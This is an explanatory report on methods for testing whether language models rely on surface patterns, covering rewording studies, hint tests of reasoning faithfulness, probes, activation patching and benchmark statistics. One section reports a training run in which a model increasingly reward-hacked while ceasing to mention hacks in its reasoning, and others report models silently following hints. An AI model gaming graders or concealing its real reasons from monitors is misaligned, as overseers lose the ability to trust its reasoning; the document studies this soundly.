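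The most helpful response to a meaningless question is often to ask the user what it means. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models before late 2025 usually accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time, while newer Claude models challenged more than 70% of them. Those prompts were readable questions based on invalid premises, not scrambled words, so the result doesn't show how the same models would respond to the Paris question.

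### Evidence from other studies

No independent group appears to have repeated the whole procedure, and the abstract of *Learning the Wrong Lessons* in the NeurIPS 2025 conference record has the same figures as the earlier preprint. In the most similar study, *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) took school mathematics questions that five small open models had got wrong. They had a language model rewrite each question in the sentence structure of a similar one that the tested model had got right. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, this corrected 154 of Granite-7B's answers, raising its score from 24.0% to 35.7%, and 57 of Qwen-7B's, raising its score from 84.5% to 88.9%.

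Williamson and colleagues attribute the original failures to unfamiliar sentence structure. But they reworded only the questions that the models had failed, so scores could not go down. When Faghih and colleagues reworded all the questions for a similar model, about as many results got worse as got better. The rewording may also have made some questions easier by removing irrelevant story details. A fair comparison would also reword the questions answered correctly, and would give the failed ones a second rewording that keeps their unfamiliar structure.

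*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) rewords ordinary benchmarks by either substituting synonyms or changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, so a tester can see which change affects the score. This separates the effects of vocabulary and grammar, but it does not test whether a model associates a particular sentence structure with a particular topic.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides the best independent support for the training experiment. It trained models on invented people, varied how strongly the form of a question correlated with an attribute such as the person's profession, and then tested several methods of detecting made-up answers. One method, which flags text to which the model assigns low probability, was almost perfect when there was no correlation and failed badly as the correlation grew stronger. Most of the other methods also got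 worse. If a shortcut makes a model confident in a wrong answer, a safeguard that looks for uncertainty may miss it.

### From training data to a test

The method behind these studies is useful even where their results are uncertain. A tester hypothesizes what shortcut a model could have learned in training, then builds inputs for which the shortcut and the task require different answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes a simple example in which a language model was trained to distinguish computer code from prose, but all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. New combinations revealed the shortcut, as they did with the network that learned where the stars and moons appeared. Given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted them by language.

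Testers who have the training data can automate much of the search. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface features and write a short program to detect each one. It keeps the features that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. In a standard entailment dataset, for instance, the odds that the right label is "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

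That figure describes only the data, so *UNMASK* adds two checks of the model. The first uses examples where the feature is present but its usual label is wrong, and tests whether the model chooses that label more often than when the feature is absent. The second removes the feature with a small edit that keeps the meaning, and measures whether the model becomes less likely to choose the label. BERT relied on nine of the ten features tested, and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. On a separate task, rating the sentiment of reviews, some features were linked to the labels, but the checks found no sign that the models used them. These are small, older classifiers, but for other models too, a pattern in the data is only a reason to test whether the model uses it.

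A tester can also start from a bad response and search the training data for a possible cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to do this for Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The method retrieves 1,000 training examples whose responses resemble the bad one and counts the features their prompts share. The most common feature becomes the suspected trigger, which the tester can add to or remove from new prompts.

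Developers of the leading models can do this with their own data. Outside testers usually can't, but they can still reason from what they know about how a model was trained. Because language models learn by predicting likely text, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely sequence of words, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was likely text and 13% when it was not. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did better overall but still did worse on unlikely text, and used more reasoning on it.

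Suppose a shop plans to release an assistant trained on its customer-service records, where most questions that begin "Can I" have the answer "yes". The assistant may have learned to answer yes to questions that begin that way. Testing for this shortcut requires a "Can I" question whose correct answer is no, such as "Can I return a swimsuit I've worn?" if the shop's policy forbids it. "Can I pay by card?" wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the correct answer is yes. The tester should pair the swimsuit question with "Does the shop take back worn swimsuits?", which has the same answer but a different opening. If the assistant wrongly answers yes to both, it probably hasn't learned the policy. If, across many such pairs, it wrongly answers yes much more often to the "Can I" version, the opening words are influencing its answers.

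## What can written reasoning and internal measurements add?

Suppose such tests show that the opening words "Can I" lead the shop's assistant to answer yes when it shouldn't. The answers alone don't show why. The assistant may not have used the returns policy, or it may have used the policy but interpreted "Can I" as "Is it ever possible to". More varied training examples might fix the first problem, and a clearer policy document might fix the second.

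Two further kinds of evidence can help separate these causes. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can often read this *chain of thought*. Anyone with a copy of a model's *weights* (its parameters) can also measure its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular question.

### Does the model mention what changed its answer?

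Written reasoning explains an answer only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the relevant information passes from the question to the answer through the written text. In unfaithful reasoning, some of that information bypasses the text, though the text may look just as convincing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of models that make a mistake in their written steps on a maths problem but still reach the right answer, without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so part of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

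A hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The tester asks again, adding "I think the answer is C, but I'm not sure", wording used in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026). If the model switches to C and argues for it without mentioning the suggestion, its reasoning has probably omitted the real cause of the switch.

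Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 academic questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or 29% of those given with a hint. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. User opinions were among the hints acknowledged least often, at 53.9%.

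Some of the silent switches may not show that the model followed the hint. Young ran each prompt once, and any added text can tip a close decision, so a model that was close to choosing either B or C might have chosen C even without a hint toward C. Hinting at D in a separate run would help show whether the model follows hints or just varies between B and C. The rates also depend on how the researcher counts acknowledgements. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

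A tester who reads only the final answers will also miss most acknowledgements of what influenced the models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the admission in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences.

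Models may be least likely to acknowledge the hints that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for anyone checking a benchmark, because the helpful shortcuts are the ones that inflate scores. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer passes with the hint and fails without it, regardless of what the model wrote.

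Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity, an explanation the researchers classify as missing the real cause. The same paper cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found leading models answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Both answers can come with plausible reasoning, but at least one must be wrong.

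Asking a model whether a change would affect its answer takes less effort than testing the change, but the model's prediction can be wrong. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared such predictions with what models did. On one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623. With a short misleading statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten tries and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the edit would not change their answers.

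If a model's answers change in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% at predicting whether they will change by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much models improved on this kind of fixed guess, and found that current models have a limited ability to predict their own behaviour. Running the changed question is more reliable than asking the model whether its answer would change.

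### What happens when a written step is wrong?

Testers can check more directly whether written reasoning affects an answer by putting an error in the reasoning. In the pencil problem, a tester could write the first step as "4 × 6 = 23" and ask the model to finish. A model that builds on this step will answer 18, while one that checks it may point out the mistake and answer 19. If the model answers 19 without mentioning the mistake or redoing the multiplication, its answer probably didn't depend on the written step.

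*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models this way, using 100 school arithmetic problems for each of five types of corruption. Each model received the beginning of a solution, intact or corrupted, and had to complete it. The table shows average accuracy.

| Corruption | Example | Intact | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | "9 × 4 = 15" | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Changed units | Minutes become seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% |
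| False claim by an authority | "The problem author thinks" a sum has an absurd result | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is" | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Unnecessary steps | A remark about someone's birth year | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Arithmetic errors mostly hurt small models. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 98% to 99%. In one problem with the corrupted step 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, with the step 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called the error a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and redid the same calculation, but did not identify the wrong step.

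The result for changed units is harder to interpret because some questions asked "How long will it take?" without specifying a unit. An answer in seconds could be correct even though it didn't match the answer key, so Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution.

A model that copies an error from the written steps becomes less accurate, but the copying shows that it used the text. If it corrects the error instead, it becomes more accurate, but this doesn't show how much it normally relies on its own reasoning, especially on problems this easy. The researchers also supplied the corrupted steps, and a model may treat a user's unfinished solution differently from its own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions that a tester might confuse: whether the model needs its reasoning, which can be tested by removing steps or demanding an early answer, and whether wrong reasoning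 constrains what the model writes next, which can be tested by inserting an error.

### A penalty that changed the wording

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning marks from an automatic grader without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model.

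Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of such hacks fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of related terms. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

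Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although two small runs are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Testers should therefore ask developers whether any part of training rewarded or penalized the written reasoning, including by accident. Even if the developers say it didn't, testers should treat reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut as weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Reasoning that does mention a shortcut is more useful because it suggests a specific feature to change in the next test. A model's written reasoning may also differ when the model recognizes a test, which a later section covers.

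### Right answers that hide bad reasoning

Many evaluators use one model to grade another's reasoning, but the grader can take a shortcut. It can solve the problem itself, see that the final answers match and approve the solution without checking its steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took maths problems with sound solutions and introduced flaws while keeping the right answer. They removed an essential step from some solutions, shuffled the steps in others, made the reasoning circular in others, and deleted necessary facts from some of the problems.

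In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the solution does not contain.

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. o1 correctly graded only 25.2% of flawed solutions with right answers, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of their problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw only school arithmetic, while the models also graded harder competition problems. People graded close to chance when a step was missing,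 so that flaw may be easy to forgive.

The models' reasoning suggested that they often solved the problem themselves and then overlooked or excused the flaws. But a language model had classified this reasoning, agreeing with people on only 74% of a sample, and some companies had supplied only summaries. Sun and colleagues therefore looked inside four open-weight models, using a method called *activation patching*. It traces part of a computation by changing some activations and observing the effect. For a flawed solution that ends in 20 and that the model has wrongly approved, the steps are:

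1. Make a copy of the solution that ends in 21.
2. Run the model on the copy and record its activations at the position of the answer.
3. Run it on the original and replace the activations there with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model finish, and see whether it still approves the solution.

The text still contains 20, but the model processes that position as if it contained 21. Replacing the activations in every layer (the successive stages of a model's processing) changed the verdict in 52–86% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing them in only one selected layer changed it in 14–47%. The answer therefore has a strong causal influence on the verdict.

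A grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, so the fault is that these models had approved the same flawed steps when the answer was right. After patching, the models excused or missed flaws much less often in their written reasoning, which supports the explanation that a right answer makes them check the steps less carefully.

### Can a probe detect the error?

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as solutions marked sound or unsound, record the activations for each, and train the classifier to predict the label. They then test it on new examples. If it succeeds, the activations contain information related to the label, though the model may not use that information when it answers.

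Sun and colleagues trained a probe on examples where the model had graded the reasoning correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe distinguished sound from unsound reasoning about 89% of the time on new examples of this kind. On the flawed solutions that had fooled the model, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%. They conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning. But the true label matched the model's verdict in every training example, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict, which would make it fail on exactly the cases that fooled the model. The result from their second probe is more convincing, because its training included those cases and it still did little better than chance on them.

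In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) checked a probe more thoroughly. Three small open-weight models solved maths problems and then judged whether their own answers were right. The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no". The researchers compared this score with a probe trained on activations from the same moment. One of their measures, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

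Like any classifier, a probe can learn a shortcut. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, it may detect length instead of correctness. The researchers recorded seven surface features of each solution: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, whether it contained the usual answer marker, and the size of the final number. For Gemma 3 12B on the MATH benchmark, a classifier that used only these features scored 0.80, while the probe scored 0.91.

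They then removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the seven features. The probes' scores on MATH fell by only 0.01–0.02, so these features cannot explain most of the probes' success there. Other surface features, or more complicated combinations of these seven, might still contribute.

The probes did much worse when their training examples came from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. These are the AUROC scores on MATH:

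| Model | Probe trained on MATH | Probe trained on GSM8K | GSM8K probe, surface features removed | Model's own yes/no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.624 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.696 |

Removing the surface features made the transferred probes worse, perhaps because the formula learned on GSM8K no longer fitted. The two benchmarks also used different numerical precision and answer-length limits, so the change of subject may not be the only cause. A probe that works on a benchmark may still fail on a company's own questions, and a tester would need labelled examples from the intended use to check.

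The size of a probe's advantage can be very uncertain even without such a change. Suppose a company can have people review 5% of a model's answers, as in the study's main comparison. Gemma got about 80 of 1,319 GSM8K answers wrong, and people would review 66 answers. Selecting those 66 with the probe caught about 39 of the wrong answers, compared with 21 for the yes/no score. The error rate among the unreviewed answers was therefore 1.44 percentage points lower with the probe, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 0.80 to 1.92. For Qwen, the estimated advantage was 0.80 points, with an interval of 0.16 to 1.52, so the benefit could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

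These intervals account only for chance in the choice of test questions. They leave out variation from generating the answers and training the probe again, so the full uncertainty is greater. Gulati and Wunder also acknowledge that the probe may track the model's belief about its answer rather than whether the answer is right. Separating the two would require cases where the model's belief is wrong.

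### Who can run these tests?

Outside evaluators can run most of the tests in this section, but not those that measure or change activations:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Hint test | Ability to send questions and read the full reasoning |
| Error in a solution supplied by the tester | Ability to send questions |
| Error in the model's own reasoning | Ability to edit the reasoning and have the model continue |
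| Grading flawed solutions | Ability to send questions |
| Yes/no confidence score | Probabilities of the model's possible next words |
| Probe or activation patching | Weights and activations |

The main obstacle to hint tests is getting access to the model's reasoning. Young could run them through an online service because the models were open-weight and many showed their reasoning. When a company provides only a summary of the reasoning, the summary may leave out the model's acknowledgement of the hint. A later section discusses what access outside evaluators need before a release.

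Editing the input can sometimes replace an internal measurement. Sun and colleagues also changed the answer in the text of the flawed solutions, which requires no access to the model's weights. This reversed 50–87% of verdicts, close to the 52–86% reversed by patching every layer. An outside evaluator could therefore have shown that the answer influenced the verdict, but not which layers carried that influence.

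## When does a drop in score show reliance on surface patterns?

Most testers cannot measure a model's activations, so they usually infer reliance on surface patterns from a lower score on changed questions. But the score may also fall because the changed questions are harder, contain mistakes or are marked differently. The evidence is strongest when the drop remains after the tester has accounted for these causes and most of the new wrong answers are the ones the suspected shortcut would produce, such as 17 for the pencil problem with blue boxes.

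### Other causes of a lower score

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 original questions right and 170 of the changed versions, a drop of five percentage points. Any of these could produce the drop without a shortcut:

- Chance: the model's answers may vary between tries, and a different 200 questions might have shown no drop.
- Harder questions: new numbers may have more digits, or a rewording may add a step.
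- Faulty questions: if 11 changed questions have the wrong answer in the key, a model that would have got 90% of them right loses about ten marks.
- Answer-format errors: the marking software may fail to find a right answer because the response has an unexpected layout.
- Output limits: a changed question may need longer working, which the software cuts off.
- A biased grader: a language model that marks the answers may expect the familiar answer and wrongly reject the new one.

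A model's failure to answer in the required format can look like sensitivity to wording. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether "Savir must be at the party" makes it probable that he will be there. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small open model, scored 13–34 points lower when the questions named people than when they used the letters X and Y. But it gave no clear yes or no to 61.5% of all questions, and the names mainly affected how often it failed to answer. When it did answer, its accuracy was 51–57% whatever nationality the names suggested.

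Ambiguous questions can cause even larger drops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 78.5% of negative questions worded with "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of those worded with "not correct" or "not valid". A question like "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" often invites agreement, so "yes" may mean "yes, he might". That answer is wrong under the literal reading used in the answer key. The 61-point gap is therefore weak evidence of bad logic.

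A model may also favour one answer whatever the question. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of the questions right by nearly always answering yes. If a tester's edits change most of the right answers from yes to no, such a model's score will fall sharply, even though it never used the wording. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, and report the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

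### Counting the answers that changed

The five-point drop is the same for any model that gets 180 originals and 170 changed versions right, but the individual pairs can differ. Here are two imaginary models:

| Result on each pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 162 | 168 |
| Original right, changed version wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Original wrong, changed version right | 8 | 2 |
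| Both versions wrong | 12 | 18 |

*McNemar's exact test* uses only the two middle rows. If the edits made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For Model A, the test calculates how often 26 tosses would split 18 to 8 or more unevenly, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] ÷ 2²⁶ ≈ 0.076

C(26,8) is the number of ways to choose 8 of the 26 pairs. For Model B, a split of 12 to 2 gives p ≈ 0.013. Researchers commonly call a result *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05, so only Model B's drop qualifies. An unpaired test would give p of about 0.13 for both models and so would not distinguish them.

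Model A may still be affected despite a p value of 0.076, because 400 pairs split in the same proportions would have given a p value below 0.01. A low p value does not identify the cause, since harder questions or a faulty answer key can produce a significant drop as easily as a shortcut can. Giving the model the original questions twice shows how many answers change without any edit. If 18 right answers become wrong on the second run, the same number after an edit is not evidence that the edit had an effect.

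Other paired methods work too, such as the permutation test that *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) used to check whether changes to the text of maths problems affected models' scores. This test repeatedly shuffles the labels "original" and "changed" and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

### Many variants of one question

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 200 pairs came from only 20 originals, each with ten variants. All 12 of Model B's new errors might then come from variants of just two originals, and they would be evidence about only those two questions.

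A standard formula shows how much this can matter when a tester estimates an average score:

Effective number of questions = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of variants, m is the number per original, and ρ measures how alike a model's results are on variants of the same original, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants, 50 for each of 100 originals. If ρ were 0.5, the 5,000 variants would give about as much information as 196 unrelated questions.

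A *mixed model* is a statistical method that takes this grouping into account. (The word "model" here means an equation, not a language model.) A simple version is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × variant + u

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a changed version. Each original question has its own u, which represents how easy it is for the language model. The tester wants to know b, the effect of the change after allowing for these differences in ease. If b is −0.5, a 90% chance of a right answer falls to about 85%, and a 50% chance falls to about 38%.

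This version lets difficulty vary between questions but assumes that the edit has the same effect, b, on all of them. If the edit makes some questions much harder and leaves others alone, the estimate of b will look more certain than it is. Testers can add a term that lets the effect vary between questions, or repeatedly resample whole questions with all their variants and see how much the estimate changes.

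### One benchmark or all similar questions?

The margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this in NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider class of similar questions.

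Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model might answer the same questions differently another time. Generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions in general, has a wider margin of error because the benchmark could also have contained easier or harder questions. Asking the same questions more times reduces the uncertainty from varying answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

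NIST applied mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The method usually gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it required more assumptions. It also separated inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. One group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and a task that involved judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument task, their answers to each table problem were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more between problems. A tester who sees scores fall on new table problems therefore has more reason to suspect the choice of problems than random variation in the answers.

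A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know its generalized accuracy, because users will not ask the benchmark's exact questions. Even this measure may be too narrow, since users' questions may not resemble the benchmark at all.

### GSM-Symbolic with better statistics

These distinctions are central to the dispute over GSM-Symbolic. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 open-weight language models from the 25 in that study and fitted a mixed-effects model with a term for each original question. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a statistically significant change in score between the original questions and the variants.

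Eight is still well above the one in 20 expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the effect is probably real for some models. The other 12 may also have been affected, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

Retesting the models also avoids an apparent error in the table published by Mirzadeh and colleagues, where five pairs of different models have identical scores and spreads on the variants. For example, two versions of Gemma 7B are both listed at 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. If one of the 25.6% figures is a copying mistake, the apparent 24-point drop for the version that scored 50% may be wrong too.

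The variants also contained larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had counted the digits in the answers instead, and noticed more three-digit answers but considered the increase unimportant. To measure the effect of larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. This total rises by one when a number becomes ten times larger. The original pencil problem, with 4, 6 and 5, would score about 2.1, and the same problem with 40 boxes would score 3.1. When they included this total in the mixed model, the change in score was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

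The researchers next tried four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt. One used simple sentences, and another divided each solution into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two, simple and structured, had the model write a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant in any of the four:

| Model | New formats with a significant change | Explanation suggested by Długosz and colleagues |
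|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | Patterns learned in training |
| Mathstral 7B | None | Patterns learned in training |
| Llama 3 8B | None | Trouble following a format while solving the problem |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | None | No specific cause |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned) | None | No specific cause |
| Gemma 2B | Simple sentences | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
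| Phi-2 | Both sentence formats | Arithmetic with larger numbers |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Simple program (p = 0.0495) | No specific cause |

These explanations are tentative. The explanation for Phi-2 is the most convincing because the effect disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. Llama 3 8B gave many empty answers in the sentence formats, so its results there partly reflect answer-format errors. An effect can also go from significant to non-significant while barely changing in size. To show that the prompt format mattered, the researchers would have to compare the effects under two formats directly.

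The re-analysis does not cover the irrelevant-clause test, which produced much larger drops. It also leaves out OpenAI's models and any models newer than the original study. It weakens the claim that a drop in score after changing only names and numbers shows a general failure of reasoning, but it gives no reason to doubt that irrelevant clauses mislead models.

### The original authors' reply

In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's average score over the 50 variant tests with its score on the 100 original questions, treating the original score as exact. By that method, the change was significant for most models. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that the original score is also uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in two appendices to their paper, where they accept that their results are not significant on that assumption.

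The choice matters a lot for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the 50 variant tests. The variant scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3 points. Averaging 50 tests gives a very precise figure, so if 87% is exact, the gap is about 19 times the average's standard error (the typical size of its chance error). But the 87% comes from a single test of 100 questions. Compared with the individual variant tests, it is 2.6 standard deviations above their average, which is unusual but much less extreme.

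The two sides are also measuring different things. Treating the original score as exact may be reasonable when testing whether a model does unusually well on those 100 published questions, perhaps because it has seen them. But anyone making a claim about mathematical reasoning in general has to allow for the choice of questions, as NIST's generalized accuracy does.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also defend their conclusion by arguing that if only the names in a question change, someone should get every version right or every version wrong, depending on whether they truly understand it. Gemma 2 9B's results varied between such versions. The wording probably caused this variation, because they used settings that remove most randomness, so their point about consistency is fair. But the variation shows only that the model falls short of an ideal reasoner, not that it follows a shortcut or that its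 score falls on average. They concede that people's results vary too, and believe this variation is extremely small, but they didn't test any people.

### Puzzles that were too long or impossible

Work by the same Apple group led to a second dispute, over whether models' low scores showed a failure of reasoning or a flaw in the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on puzzles of increasing size. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, they also began to write less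 reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. In its River Crossing puzzles, actors and their agents share a boat. The puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to avoid writing very long lists of moves. When he asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered the method without being able to carry it out.

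Output limits cannot directly explain the collapse at around eight disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, and the main models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of the 255. A model that had just stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

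A partial replication supports each side on one puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, it succeeded reliably even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three. The size of a puzzle is a poor guide to its difficulty because a larger boat allows a simple routine: one pair stays aboard and ferries the others across.

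The corrected results are good evidence that models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures. They are much weaker evidence of reliance on surface patterns, because the larger puzzles were also harder. Even a model with only a 1% chance of error per move would complete 31 moves 73% of the time but 255 moves only 8% of the time. However, a fixed error rate does not fully explain the results. If the first mistake typically came around move 40 whatever the size of the puzzle, models would fail roughly half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Keeping track of more disks probably makes each move harder.

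Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. This is the finding closest to a familiarity effect, since Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. But the two puzzles also have different rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the three-pair version. A fairer test would retell the Tower of Hanoi as an unfamiliar story that requires the same moves.

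### How do people do on the same questions?

Giving people the changed questions helps to show whether the questions are sound. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reworded trick problems so that the number of people in them no longer mattered. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22% and GLM-4's from 65.3% to 28%, while people found the new problems easier. In 52.8% of the models' errors, the working still included the number of people. Errors that fit the original method, on problems that people found easier, are good evidence that the familiar wording misled the models.

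*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 30 pairs of riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solver has to realize that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

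People's results on the altered riddles make it unlikely that these were just bad questions. Fascendini and colleagues also found that 90.8% of the models' errors on them came from looking for a trick. To check for memorization, they gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model recalled a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version, which is what reliance on the familiar wording would produce.

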